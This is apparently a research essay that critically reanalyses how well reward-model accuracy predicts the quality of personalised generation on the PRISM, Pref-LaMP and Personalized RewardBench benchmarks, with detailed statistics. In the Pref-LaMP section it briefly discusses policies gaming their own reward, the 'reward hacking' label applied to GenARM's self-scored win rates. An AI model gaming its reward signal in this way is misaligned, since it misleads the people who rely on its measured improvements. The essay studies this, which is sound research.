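Measurement noise pulls correlations towards zero. If chance partly determines two sets of scores, their rankings will agree less than the true rankings do. Statisticians call this *attenuation*, and the usual approximation is

$$r_{\text{observed}} \approx r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{rel}_x \times \text{rel}_y}$$

where $\text{rel}_x$ and $\text{rel}_y$ are the reliabilities of the two measures. In this setting, the reliability of a measure is the share of the variance between methods' scores that comes from real differences between the methods. If both reliabilities are 0.5, a true correlation of 0.8 appears as 0.4. The formula is for ordinary (Pearson) correlations, but noise shrinks tau in much the same way.

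The reliability of reward model accuracy looks decent, at around three quarters. Across the eight methods that have both measures, accuracy has a standard deviation of about 8 points, or a variance of about 63. A standard error of 4 points accounts for about 16 of that variance.

The reliability of policy accuracy is much more doubtful. At 7B, its standard deviation across methods is only 3.2 points, less than the standard error of a single score. The spread can be this small because every method ranks the same pairs with the help of the same policy, so the methods share much of their error, and the shared part cancels out when they are compared. The remaining error depends on how often two methods rank a pair differently. If they differ on 10% of pairs, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 2.7 points and the reliability is about 0.64. If they differ on 30%, the standard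 error is 4.6 points and noise alone could account for all the variation between methods.

If the reliability of policy accuracy is 0.3, a true correlation of 0.8 would show up as about 0.38, which is inside the range of 0.30 to 0.48 that Rezk and colleagues report for the Pearson correlations on PRISM. Their data are therefore compatible with a strong relationship but don't demonstrate one. It would be a mistake to correct the published values by dividing out the noise, because the formula assumes that the errors in the two measures are independent. Here both measures are calculated from the same 139 pairs, so a method whose reward happens to suit those pairs can gain on both at once, which would push the correlation up.

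### How stable is tau?

The taus calculated from the published averages differ somewhat from the paper's, as they did on TL;DR. Counting concordant and discordant pairs of methods gives about 0.14 at 0.5B, 0.21 at 1.5B, 0.36 at 3B and 0.43 at 7B. These values rise with policy size, but that may not mean accuracy becomes a better guide as the policy grows.

But the last increase in tau, from 0.36 to 0.43, comes from a single pair of methods swapping places. At 3B, MPU was ahead of PReF by one correct answer out of 417, and at 7B PReF was ahead by five. No other change in the order affected tau. The four sizes also aren't independent experiments, since they share the same reward models and test pairs.

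The 7B tau of 0.43 is no more reliable. PReF, MPU, LoRe, LoRe-Alt and MPU-Avg all have policy accuracies between 56.35% and 59.23%, a range of four test pairs out of 139. Ten of the 28 comparisons in tau are between these five methods. Tau would be 0.71 if the method with the more accurate reward model had the higher policy accuracy in all ten, and zero if it had the lower in all ten. Neither extreme is likely, but changing a few test pairs could easily move tau by 0.2 in either direction. About 9% of random orderings of eight methods would give a tau of 0.43 or higher.

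Replacing the reward model accuracies with those from the full test set raises tau to 0.50 at 7B. Reducing noise in one measure should raise tau if the underlying relationship is positive, but the increase reflects only one more concordant pair. A better test would compute policy accuracy on all the available preference pairs. The 139 users supplied about 2,000, and if half were free for testing, the standard error of each score would fall from about 4 points to 1.5.

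### The disputed LoRe result

Global RM's win contradicts an earlier result on the same dataset. *LoRe* reported an accuracy of 71.0% on new PRISM users, compared with 61.0% for a global reward model, 59.0% for PAL and 58.2% for VPL. New users had, on average, fewer than four labelled examples. *LoRe* divided 1,286 users equally into training users and new ones and repeated the experiment with 20 random splits, so a small sample can't explain the ten-point gain.

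In hindsight, it looks odd that LoRe scored 71.0% on both training users and new users, when every other method did worse on new users. PAL, for example, dropped from 70.8% to 59.0%. The paper presents LoRe's result as evidence that it generalises well, which is reasonable if the data are sound. But it would mean that LoRe could learn as much about a new user from four examples as it had learned about the users it was trained on.

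Rezk and colleagues say that LoRe's released code doesn't reproduce its PRISM results. They attribute this to problems in how the dataset was prepared, and cite an issue filed on the project's public code page. It's unclear how much of the ten-point gain would remain after a corrected run.

The new figures for LoRe don't settle that, because Rezk and colleagues used a different setup from the original. *LoRe* started from an off-the-shelf Skywork reward model with 4,096-dimensional embeddings. For its more complex datasets, the original code also included a penalty that kept the learned model close to that starting point. Rezk and colleagues trained on the 0.5B Qwen2.5 model, with no pretrained reward model and no penalty. Their 56.53% for LoRe and 60.33% for LoRe-Alt may therefore understate how well the method works with a stronger base. Eldagla and colleagues kept LoRe's shared components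 and improved on its predictive accuracy by separating the population's shared preferences from individual ones.

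## Pref-LaMP: accuracy against titles the users wrote

On TL;DR and PRISM, Rezk and colleagues could only test how well each method ranks existing responses. To judge the text that a steered policy generates, they needed to know what each user would have written for the same prompt. They therefore built Pref-LaMP, a benchmark of research papers, where every abstract comes with a title its author chose. The policy generates a title from the abstract, and they compare it with the real one.

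At every policy size, reward model accuracy had a slightly negative correlation with how close the generated titles were to the ones users wrote. Policy accuracy was no better a predictor.

### Building the preference pairs

The papers come from *LaMP* (2023), a benchmark of seven personalisation tasks, including writing titles for scholarly papers. Each user is a researcher with a history of abstracts and titles. The researcher's own title is the chosen response, so Rezk and colleagues only had to find a rejected one.

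At first, a language model wrote the rejected titles. But a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal representations, could identify these titles by the traces that machine generation leaves. A reward model trained on such pairs could have become very accurate just by recognising machine text. Pref-LaMP therefore uses rejected titles written by people. An embedding model turned each abstract into a vector, and the rejected response is the title of one of the papers with the most similar abstracts.

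This solves one problem but creates another, because the rejected title now describes a different paper. Suppose a researcher's abstract presents a way to rank answers in online health forums. The chosen title is "Learning to rank answers in online health forums", and the rejected one, from a similar paper, is "Detecting misleading advice in patient communities". Anyone who has read the abstract can pick the right title without knowing the researcher's taste.

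Accuracy on Pref-LaMP therefore probably measures mainly how well a reward model matches titles to abstracts. The results fit that reading. All three global reward models scored between 84% and 85%, while LoRe scored 65.6%, MPU-Avg 67.3%, and three other personalised reward models 54% or less. The personalised models' designs also allow them to learn this matching, so their much lower scores also suggest that they trained poorly.

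It also limits how much even an accurate reward could help. The policy has the abstract in its prompt and will write a title about it without a reward, so rewarding it for staying on the subject reinforces what it already does.

### What ROUGE and BERTScore measure

Rezk and colleagues compared the generated titles with the real ones using ROUGE-1, ROUGE-L and BERTScore. ROUGE-1 measures the overlap of individual words, and ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed (*Measuring What Makes You Unique*, 2025). BERTScore compares vector representations of the words, so synonyms can also raise the score.

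The usual form of ROUGE-1 combines precision and recall:

$$\text{ROUGE-1} = \frac{2m}{a+b}$$

where $m$ is the number of shared words and $a$ and $b$ are the lengths of the two texts. If the policy writes "A neural model for ranking answers in health forums", it shares four words with the author's title above. The titles have nine and eight words, so the score is 8/17, or 47 on the 0-to-100 scale that the study uses. "Ranking" gets no credit for resembling "rank" here, though it would under BERTScore.

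Using the author's own published title means that outside annotators don't have to guess what the author would prefer. *Personalized Generation In Large Model Era* (2025), a survey, points out that only the target user can accurately say whether a text suits them, and *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (2026) notes that outside annotators can't see the user's preferences.

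However, neither kind of measure separates personal style from subject matter. Suppose the author of the health forum paper often opens titles with a question, but didn't this time. If the policy has learned this habit and puts "Who can you trust?" in front of its title, ROUGE-1 drops from 47 to 38, although the author might have liked the addition. According to *PREF* (2025), which proposes a way to evaluate personalised text without a reference, BERTScore is also insensitive to who the answer is for.

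Agreement between the measures is therefore only weak reassurance. On LaMP's news headline task, *Test-Time Personalization* (2026) replaced ROUGE with a similarity score based on sentence embeddings, and the methods ranked in the same order. It also used a strong language model, given the user's history, to rate headlines from 1 to 10. The ratings correlated with ROUGE at only 0.099. The paper concludes that the model can't recognise individual style, but the correlation would be just as low if the model were right about style and ROUGE were wrong, so it doesn't show which to trust.

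### Correlations with title quality

Rezk and colleagues report these values of Kendall's tau with ROUGE-1. A method's win rate is the share of its guided titles that its own reward model scores higher than the unguided ones.

| Measure | 0.5B policy | 1.5B policy | 3B policy | 7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model accuracy | −0.126 | −0.126 | −0.148 | −0.114 |
| Policy accuracy | −0.017 | −0.054 | −0.158 | −0.112 |
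| Win rate | −0.135 | −0.188 | −0.112 | −0.034 |

A tau of −0.11 to −0.15 for reward model accuracy means that the more accurate of two methods wrote the better titles in about 43% to 44% of comparisons. That is slightly below the 50% expected by chance, but the difference is probably noise. Nine methods have win rates, and with nine unrelated methods tau has a standard error of about 0.27, so every value in the table lies within one standard error of zero.

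If tau were calculated from averages for nine methods, without ties, it could take only certain values, such as −0.056, −0.111 and −0.167. Most of the published values fall between these, so Rezk and colleagues probably correlated individual training runs, as they also seem to have done on TL;DR. Using runs gives more data points, but three runs of the same method are far from independent.

These correlations are still more informative than those with policy accuracy on the other two datasets, because ROUGE-1 measures text that the policy wrote. Four values this close to −0.1 are hard to reconcile with a strong positive relationship between accuracy and title quality. But the four values aren't fully independent, because the four sizes share the same reward models, as on PRISM.

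### Different reward models, the same ROUGE score

The results for the 7B policy show why no ranking was likely to emerge:

| Method | Reward model accuracy (%) | ROUGE-1 | Win rate by its own reward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global RM | 84.96 | 45.96 | 99.9 |
| MPU-Avg | 67.3 | 45.92 | 69.9 |
| LoRe | 65.60 | 45.97 | 73.7 |
| Unguided policy | – | 45.46 | – |
| In-context learning with retrieval | – | 48.9 | – |

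Global RM is 19 points more accurate than LoRe, but LoRe's titles score 0.01 points higher. If the real and generated titles each had ten words, each shared word would add 10 points to a title's score, so LoRe's lead would amount to about six extra matching words across the roughly 6,200 titles the new users supplied. Tau still counts this difference as a full discordant pair.

The scores are so close that the reward may not have changed the text at all. Possibly it rarely changed the order of the candidate tokens, because their weighted rewards differed too little to outweigh the policy's log-probabilities. Rewarding only the last token, the extreme example from Rashid and colleagues, would have the same effect.

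The way Rezk and colleagues set the weight $\lambda$ makes the hypothesis more plausible. Their criterion was the harmonic mean of ROUGE-1, policy accuracy and inverse perplexity. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, so its inverse rewards fluent text. A harmonic mean depends most on its smallest term. With a ROUGE-1 of 0.46, a policy accuracy of 0.80 and a perplexity of 4 (an inverse of 0.25), it is

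$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{0.46} + \frac{1}{0.80} + \frac{1}{0.25}} \approx 0.40$$

In a hypothetical example, a larger $\lambda$ raises policy accuracy to 0.90 but also raises perplexity to 5. The mean falls to 0.36, so the tuning keeps the smaller $\lambda$. Any weight that noticeably disrupts the policy's writing risks the same result. Since the criterion also includes ROUGE-1, a reward that makes titles worse tends to get a small weight, and the method then scores close to the unguided policy. This would make the scores for good and bad reward models more similar.

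The win rates complicate the hypothesis. Global RM scored its own guided titles above the unguided ones 99.9% of the time. If identical titles count as ties, nearly every title must have changed. But changing one word can be enough for a win. If guidance replaces "approach" with "method" and the author used neither, the reward can rise while ROUGE-1 stays the same. LoRe and MPU-Avg had lower win rates, so many of their titles may not have changed at all.

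All three methods also improve on the unguided policy by nearly the same amount, half a point, or about one more matching word in every 20 titles. Three very different rewards are unlikely to have produced the same gain independently, so a shared cause, such as a difference between the guided and unguided decoding procedures, seems more plausible. Running the guided decoder with $\lambda = 0$ would test this. Counting how many titles stay the same when the reward is switched on would test the main hypothesis directly.

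VPL and LoRe-Alt are much less stable than the methods in the table, with scores that vary by 8 to 15 points between training runs. If two runs of a method scored 46 and a third failed and scored 25, the method would average 39 and rank well below Global RM and LoRe, even though most of its runs matched theirs. The ranking by ROUGE-1 therefore depends partly on which methods had failed runs, and a reward model's average accuracy does little to predict how often its training will fail.

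### Judging a reward by itself

GenARM has the largest gap between win rate and title quality. With the 7B policy, its guided titles beat the unguided ones 99.8% of the time by its own reward. But when compared with the titles users wrote, the guided titles score slightly lower than the unguided ones. GenARM improved ROUGE-1 only with the 0.5B policy.

Win rates of this kind are circular. Guided decoding chooses tokens partly for their reward, so a higher reward shows only that the decoding worked as intended. If the reward model wrongly favours long titles, guidance will lengthen the titles and the same reward model will score them higher. Rezk and colleagues note that such evaluation systematically hides errors in the reward and is common in research on training language models with human feedback.

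They call the high win rates severe reward hacking. The circularity is clear, but the ROUGE scores don't support so strong a label. A reward model might improve a title in ways that word overlap doesn't measure, or swap words without making any real difference. Either would produce a high win rate and a flat ROUGE-1 without the policy exploiting any serious error. GenARM's lower score is better evidence of harm, though the difference is marginal.

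VPL failed in a different way. At 7B, its guided titles won only 48.4% of the time when scored by its own reward, so steering towards the reward didn't reliably raise it. We would expect this if VPL's rewards for unfinished titles were only weakly related to its reward for the finished one, although some identical titles could also have lowered the figure.

Pref-LaMP is also a better test of token-level rewards than TL;DR, where GenARM's reward model was barely better than chance. On Pref-LaMP its reward model is about 84% accurate, but its titles still improved only with the smallest policy. Poor rewards for unfinished text therefore can't be the whole explanation. For GenARM, a likelier cause is that it learned to match titles to abstracts, which the policy could already do.

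### Ranking titles and writing them

Even a reward model that had learned an author's taste could rank titles well but guide decoding badly. To rank a test pair, it compares two finished titles, both written by competent researchers. During decoding, it has to score several candidates for every token, including some that no researcher would have written. The test pairs contain no titles like these, so accuracy doesn't measure whether the reward model scores them far too highly.

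The reward model's mistakes also matter more during decoding than when measuring policy accuracy. Policy accuracy depends on the total score over a whole response, so one odd score among many good ones may not affect the ranking. Rezk and colleagues describe decoding as a contest between the policy's log-probabilities and the reward, in which either can dominate from one token to the next. Here, one odd score can put a bad token into the text, and because every later token has to follow from it, the response may change length or drift off topic.

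Even a small error rate per token can affect many titles. If the reward forces a bad choice 3% of the time, a 15-token title has a $0.97^{15}$, or 63%, chance of containing no bad tokens, so more than a third of titles would contain at least one. Almost all 200-token answers would contain at least one.

Rezk and colleagues present the derailment account as preliminary, and it explains only some of their results. Derailed titles should score clearly worse than unguided ones, so derailment could explain the collapsed runs of VPL or LoRe-Alt. It doesn't explain why Global RM, LoRe and MPU-Avg all score about half a point above the unguided policy. The simpler explanation for those three is that the reward had little influence on the text.

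### In-context learning with retrieval

The best results at 7B came from in-context learning with retrieval, which uses no reward model. It finds the user's past examples that are most relevant to the new abstract and puts them in the prompt. With five examples, the 7B policy reached a ROUGE-1 of 48.9, about three points higher than the best reward-guided method and 3.4 higher than the same policy without examples. Rezk and colleagues put the advantage at three to five points in the first version of the study and later revised it to about three.

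Retrieved examples consistently helped more than random ones from the same user. Scores also rose with the number of examples in the prompt, with no sign of levelling off in the larger policies.

In-context learning beat every reward-guided method with 3B and 7B policies, but not with 0.5B and 1.5B policies, where several personalised rewards gave a small improvement over the unguided policy. Small language models are generally worse at picking up a pattern from a few examples, so someone running a small personalised model on a phone couldn't assume that the 7B result would hold.

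Rezk and colleagues conclude that personalisation is possible on this task but that guided decoding fails to achieve it. The comparison isn't quite even, however, because all the reward models use a base model with 0.5 billion parameters, whatever the size of the policy. With in-context learning, the 7B policy processes the user's history itself, using 14 times as many parameters. That alone could explain why in-context learning improves with scale while reward guidance falls behind. A 7B reward model would make the comparison fairer, although using it to score several candidates per token would take a lot of compute.

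Some of the improvement may also be unrelated to individual taste. Five examples show the policy how long academic titles usually are, how they use colons and how much detail they include. No baseline in the study puts another researcher's titles in the prompt, so it's unclear how much of the 3.4 points comes from learning about this author and how much from learning about titles in general.

The gain also differs between models. *MoF* (2026), which studies personalisation for models that users can reach only through an interface, tested GPT-4o-mini on LaMP's original title task. ROUGE-1 rose from 42.2 to 43.4 with one example and to 43.3 with two. BLEU, which also counts matching phrases, rose from 3.1 to 4.5 with one example and to 4.0 with two. The ROUGE-1 gain is about a third of the gain on Pref-LaMP. The two experiments use different models, data and numbers of examples, so their results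 don't contradict each other, but the three-point gain on Pref-LaMP shouldn't be taken as typical.

### How far one title task generalises

Titles are an unusual test of personalisation because they are short and the paper's content largely determines their wording, which leaves little room for style to affect the overlap. A reward model that had learned someone's taste in long explanations might clearly improve a full answer but barely improve a dozen words. But longer text would also give guidance more chances to go wrong, so it's hard to say which way the results would change.

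A published title also reflects more than one person's taste, because most papers have several authors, and journals and reviewers ask for changes. What people write can also differ from what they would like an assistant to write for them. Someone with a dry style may like a livelier suggestion, even though it would score lower on ROUGE-1.

Having only one reference title per abstract is a limited problem for comparing methods. The score for any single abstract is very noisy, because its author could have chosen many other titles, but much of that noise averages out over thousands of abstracts. In-context learning with retrieval improved ROUGE-1 by three points, so the metric can detect a gain of that size in this setup. If reward guidance had brought the titles as close to the authors' wording, the benchmark would have shown it. However, averaging doesn't remove the bias against good titles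 that use different words from the single reference.

Rezk and colleagues acknowledge that their findings need testing on other kinds of personalisation, such as dialogue, values and humour. A more direct test of the link between accuracy and performance would need rejected responses that answer the same prompt equally well but in a style the user dislikes. A reward model could then reach high accuracy only by learning something about the user that the policy hasn't already learned.

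## Personalized RewardBench: six reward models tested by best-of-N and PPO

On Pref-LaMP, a reward model could reject the wrong title without any information about the user. In April 2026, Ma and colleagues tried to remove that shortcut with Personalized RewardBench, a benchmark in which both responses answer the same question competently but only one covers what the user wanted. They also tested whether accuracy on the benchmark predicts how well a reward model works in use, and concluded that it does, much better than accuracy on two earlier personalised benchmarks. If they are right, the weak correlations on TL;DR, PRISM and Pref-LaMP may come partly from poor test pairs.

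### Answers that follow or avoid a rubric

Salemi and Zamani (2025) had already assembled suitable questions about arts, lifestyle and society in *LaMP-QA*. Each user's earlier questions serve as a profile, and each new question comes with a longer explanation of what the user wants to know. The *rubric* is a list of key aspects taken from that explanation, about five per question in the test set. *Learning from Natural Language Feedback for Personalized Question Answering* (2025) favours LaMP-QA over the older LaMP partly because LaMP, like Pref-LaMP, has only one reference text per prompt.

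Ma and colleagues used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to write both responses in each of 2,830 pairs, with a limit of 100 words per response. For the chosen response, they gave the model the question, the user's past posts and the rubric, and asked it to cover the rubric's aspects. For the rejected response, they told it that the user did not want to see those aspects. Human raters scored every response against the rubric, giving the chosen ones an average of 0.97 out of 1 and the rejected ones 0.12. Ma and colleagues report that the raters also found both responses to be of high general quality.

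In the published example, a doctoral student who is bored with their project asks whether to tell their supervisor. The chosen response recommends talking openly with the supervisor and changing the method. The rejected response suggests moving the research towards the student's newer interests but never mentions the supervisor. Someone who knew nothing about this student could see that the rejected response doesn't answer the question.

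Ma and colleagues use this kind of overlap between personal rubrics and ordinary good advice to explain why reward models without access to the user's profile still reach accuracies of 70–75%. No reward model they tested exceeded 75.94% in any domain. Gemini 3 Flash scored between 97.8% and 99.1% when given the true rubric, and they attribute the gap of more than 20 points to preferences specific to each user.

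The near-perfect score shows that the labels are consistent with the rubrics, which is reassuring but unsurprising, since the rubrics determined how the model wrote the responses. The score doesn't show that the users would have made the same choices, because they never saw either response.

The pairs seem fairly free of stylistic giveaways. A classifier that used only the frequencies of words like "the" and "of" identified the chosen response 61–65% of the time, even after training on the benchmark's own labels. Paraphrasing every response changed the accuracy of six reward models by at most 2.1 points.

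### The downstream test

Ma and colleagues used the same six reward models, three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and three from InternLM2. They steered a 0.5B Qwen2.5 policy with each one, using best-of-16 and, separately, PPO. The 32B Qwen2.5 model then judged every response against the user's rubric, giving each aspect 0, 1 or 2 points.

The table shows accuracies averaged over the three domains and the judge's average scores:

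| Reward model | Accuracy (%) | Best-of-16 score | PPO score |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 71.0 | 0.2261 | 0.3332 |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 68.6 | 0.1871 | 0.1419 |
| Skywork-V2-1B | 67.1 | 0.1904 | 0.1653 |
| Skywork-V2-3B | 67.0 | 0.1895 | 0.0933 |
| InternLM2-20B | 66.1 | 0.1793 | 0.0768 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.5 | 0.2193 | 0.3287 |
| Original policy | – | 0.1363 | 0.1363 |

Ma and colleagues compared the accuracy ranking with the two downstream rankings. They did the same with accuracy on the Chatbot Arena and PRISM parts of PersonalRewardBench, an earlier benchmark with a confusingly similar name:

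| Accuracy measured on | Spearman, best-of-16 | Spearman, PPO | Weighted tau, best-of-16 | Weighted tau, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized RewardBench | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Chatbot Arena part | 0.09 | 0.03 | −0.07 | −0.15 |
| PRISM part | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

Personalized RewardBench has the highest value in every column. Ma and colleagues describe its correlation with downstream performance as strong, which overstates a Spearman correlation of 0.26. The ordinary Kendall's tau, calculated from their scores, is 0.20 for best-of-16 and 0.33 for PPO, close to the values Rezk and colleagues reported for TL;DR and PRISM.

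### Weighted tau and the top place

Weighted tau is higher than ordinary tau here because it gives more importance to pairs near the top of a ranking. If $p_i$ is a reward model's place in the accuracy ranking, the weight of a pair and the coefficient are

$$w_{ij} = \frac{1}{p_i + p_j}, \qquad \tau_w = \frac{\sum_{\text{concordant}} w_{ij} - \sum_{\text{discordant}} w_{ij}}{\sum_{\text{all pairs}} w_{ij}}$$

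The pair in first and second place has a weight of 1/3, and the pair in fifth and sixth place only 1/11. For best-of-16, the nine concordant pairs have a total weight of 1.61 and the six discordant ones 0.79, so

$$\tau_w = \frac{1.61 - 0.79}{2.41} \approx 0.34$$

This emphasis suits someone who only wants the best reward model, but the result depends on which ranking the weights come from. InternLM2-1.8B is last in accuracy, so the misordered pairs that include it get little weight. It is second in both downstream rankings, and taking the weights from those rankings instead would lower the coefficients to 0.28 and 0.35.

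With six models, placing one correctly can also raise the correlation a lot. InternLM2-7B is first in all three rankings, so all five of its pairs are concordant, and they carry 45% of the total weight in weighted tau. A benchmark that always put the best model first and ordered the other five at random would average a weighted tau of 0.45 and a Spearman correlation of 0.43. The published values for best-of-16 are below these averages, and those for PPO are close to them. The positive correlations therefore come from InternLM2-7B's first place, and there is no sign that accuracy predicts the order of the other five.

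Rank-biased overlap, another of the paper's measures, shows this even more clearly. It compares the top one, the top two and so on of two rankings, giving less weight to each longer list. Agreement on first place adds exactly 0.2 to the score. Personalized RewardBench scores 0.5732 in both tests and the older benchmarks score 0.3732, so its entire advantage on this measure equals the amount added for agreeing on the top model.

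### Six data points

A benchmark with no predictive value would still rank the right model first one time in six. An exact permutation test, which counts the possible orderings, gives no stronger support for the ranking as a whole.

Six models can be ranked in 720 ways. For best-of-16, 237 of these rankings give a Spearman correlation of 0.26 or higher and another 237 give −0.26 or lower, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.66. For PPO it is about 0.50. With only six models, a correlation would have to reach 0.89 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The six models also come from only two series, so they are less varied than six unrelated reward models would be.

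A rank correlation is much stronger evidence when it comes from more models. *RehearsalBench* (2026), which tests whether AI can predict the effects of changing a company, compares the ranking of 12 models on the benchmark with their ranking on real changes. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.92 (p = 0.0002, one-sided permutation test).

In an appendix, Ma and colleagues argue that their rankings are statistically robust. Each accuracy in each domain is based on between 767 and 1,074 pairs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±3 points.

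More pairs give a better estimate of how accurate InternLM2-7B is, but the correlation is still based on only six reward models. Even if all six accuracies were measured perfectly, six other reward models might give a very different correlation.

Research on summarisation metrics suggests how much this matters. In *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021) split both the summarisation systems and the documents in half. They calculated a 95% interval for a metric's correlation with human ratings on one half, then checked whether it contained the correlation on the other. Intervals that allowed only for the choice of documents did so 58–70% of the time on three datasets. Allowing for the choice of systems as well raised this to 82–98%. The intervals in Ma and colleagues' appendix likewise allow only for the choice of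 test pairs.

The accuracies may also be less certain than those intervals suggest. Four of the six averages lie within 2.5 points of each other. In the paraphrasing test, three models' accuracies on the original wording differ from their main accuracies by five to seven points. Skywork-V2-8B, for example, scores 62.0% instead of 68.6%. The reason is unclear, but the difference is too large to be sampling error. Using this second set of accuracies would raise the Spearman correlation for best-of-16 from 0.26 to 0.43.

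### The effect of removing one model

InternLM2-1.8B is the least accurate of the six by more than 11 points, yet its best-of-16 score is second only to InternLM2-7B's. Spearman's rho is calculated from the squared differences $d_i$ between a model's places in the two rankings:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 26}{6 \times 35} \approx 0.26$$

InternLM2-1.8B is sixth in one ranking and second in the other, so it contributes 16 of the 26 in the sum of squared rank differences. Without it, the correlation rises to 0.70 for best-of-16 and 0.90 for PPO. Removing InternLM2-7B instead would lower the correlations to −0.30 and −0.10. The same experiment could therefore appear to show a strong positive relationship or a weak negative one, depending on which model is left out.

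Machine translation researchers have met this problem before, usually when outliers made a metric look better. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) reports that leading metrics correlated with human judgement at up to 0.9 across many translation systems, but that some correlations were negative among the four best. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, found a similar pattern for ROUGE, whose agreement with human ratings came mostly from large, easy differences between systems. Its tau with those ratings was 0.45 and 0.73 on two datasets, but 0.08 and 0.0 among pairs of systems less than half a point apart.

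In Ma and colleagues' data, the largest difference in accuracy predicts the wrong order of downstream performance. Excluding InternLM2-1.8B from the analysis for that reason would be a mistake. Anyone using the benchmark to screen reward models would have discarded it, and a downstream test should reveal such errors.

Length might explain the reversal. Both responses in a test pair are limited to 100 words, so a reward model that scores longer answers higher gains little on the benchmark. The judge gives points for every aspect covered, and longer answers have room for more aspects. If InternLM2-1.8B scores longer answers higher, it could rank the test pairs badly and still select responses that the judge scores highly. Comparing the lengths of the responses each reward model selected would test this.

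### Choosing the top scorer

Choosing the reward model with the highest benchmark accuracy would have worked well, because that model, InternLM2-7B, also has the highest average score in both downstream tests. But if InternLM2-7B were too expensive to run, the next choice by accuracy would be Skywork-V2-8B, which ranks fifth of the six models in best-of-16 and fourth in PPO.

The success also depends on averaging over the domains. These results use the published scores for each domain separately:

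| Domain | Most accurate reward model | Its place, best-of-16 | Its place, PPO | Spearman, best-of-16 | Spearman, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts | Skywork-V2-8B | 5th | 5th | −0.49 | −0.26 |
| Lifestyle | InternLM2-7B | 1st | 1st | 0.14 | −0.03 |
| Society | InternLM2-7B | 1st | 2nd | 0.26 | −0.09 |

In the arts domain, Skywork-V2-8B leads InternLM2-7B by 0.6 points, far less than the margin of error, so it is reasonable to treat the two as tied and try both. The PPO correlation is slightly negative in every domain but 0.37 for the averages, so the positive figure is weak evidence of a relationship.

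The best-of-N and PPO tests don't independently confirm each other, because they use the same reward models, questions and judge. Their rankings differ only in the order of Skywork-V2-8B and Skywork-V2-3B.

### Is the comparison with older benchmarks fair?

Personalized RewardBench has an advantage over the other two benchmarks because the downstream test uses the same questions and rubrics. The model that wrote the benchmark's test pairs also judges the policy's responses. Accuracy on Chatbot Arena or PRISM has to predict performance on different questions, judged by different criteria. The fairest comparison would use a downstream task that doesn't come from any of the three.

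The way the older benchmark was built may also have made it hard to tell general reward models apart. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* kept only pairs on which five language model judges disagreed strongly. This selects controversial pairs, which is sensible for testing personalisation, but it also pushes the accuracy of models that know nothing about the user towards 50%. Without any personal information, a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge scored 56.7% on the Chatbot Arena part and 54.4% on the PRISM part. The Chatbot Arena part has only 1,338 pairs, so if the six reward models scored similarly, chance would largely determine their order. We would then expect a correlation near zero, whether or not accuracy matters downstream.

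The responses in Personalized RewardBench differ from those a reward model must score in use. The judge gave the benchmark's rejected responses an average of 0.39, although they were written to avoid the rubric. The small policy's own responses averaged 0.14, and even the best of 16 reached only 0.23. A reward model can therefore tell a strong response from a mediocre one, as the benchmark requires, but still be poor at finding the best of 16 weak ones. Razin and colleagues described this problem with off-policy responses.

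The judge agreed with the human raters on 97.5% of the benchmark's pairs, but the two responses in each pair differ greatly in how well they cover the rubric. Agreement on such clear cases doesn't show that the judge can rank models as close together as the three Skywork models, whose best-of-16 scores differ by only 0.003.

### PPO without a penalty, and reward models without profiles

Ma and colleagues ran PPO with the penalty for drifting from the original policy set to zero, so the policy was free to exploit errors in the reward. When InternLM2-20B or Skywork-V2-3B supplied the reward, the policy's average score was lower after training than before.

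The domain scores suggest that some training runs collapsed. With Skywork-V2-8B as the reward model, the policy scored 0.36 on lifestyle questions but 0.02 on questions about society. InternLM2-20B's policy scored below 0.01 in two domains, so its responses there covered almost none of the rubric. Seven of the 18 domain scores after PPO are below the original policy's. The ranking may therefore reflect how well each reward model withstands unrestrained optimisation, or which runs failed. Repeating the runs with a penalty would help separate these explanations from the effect of accuracy.

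The correlations also all come from general reward models that saw no user profile. We can use them to judge whether accuracy at recognising good advice carries over to selecting it, but not whether accuracy at predicting an individual's taste carries over to selecting what that person would like. When Ma and colleagues added the profile to such models' prompts, accuracy fell. Using a separate model to first predict the rubric from the profile restored accuracy and often raised it above the original level.

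Ma and colleagues also trained several personalised reward models, including VPL and PAL, and tested them with and without profiles. With an 8B Llama model as the base, profiles raised accuracy in 12 of 15 combinations of method and domain. VPL's accuracy on lifestyle questions rose from 67.3% to 70.5%. They didn't run best-of-16 or PPO with any of these models, so we don't know whether that three-point gain would have produced better responses.

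## Choosing among 64 candidates for a particular user

The policy in the best-of-16 test on Personalized RewardBench had only 0.5 billion parameters, and most of its responses covered little of what the user wanted. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) used a 7-billion-parameter policy and sampled up to 64 responses per prompt to test whether some already suit the user and whether a reward model can find them. By the paper's measure, some do, but general reward models rarely pick them.

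The paper gives no reward model accuracies on preference pairs, so it cannot show whether accuracy correlates with performance. It does suggest that accuracy can mislead, because a reward model may be good at the comparisons in a benchmark but useless for those required in best-of-N.

### The oracle and four general reward models

The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, with part of the user's history or a summary of it in the prompt. Three of the nine datasets come from LaMP (news headlines, paper titles and reworded tweets) and three from LaMP-QA. In the other three, the policy has to explain why a user would like a book on Amazon or a business on Yelp or Google Maps. Every prompt has a reference text, and a response's quality is its ROUGE-L score against that reference, as on Pref-LaMP.

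To find the upper limit, Ma, Zhang and Zhao used *oracle best-of-N*, which keeps the response with the highest ROUGE-L. No deployed system could do this, because it requires the reference. The oracle's gain over a single response is the *headroom*, and a reward model's share of it is

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{score of the reward model's choice} - \text{score of a single response}}{\text{score of the oracle's choice} - \text{score of a single response}}$$

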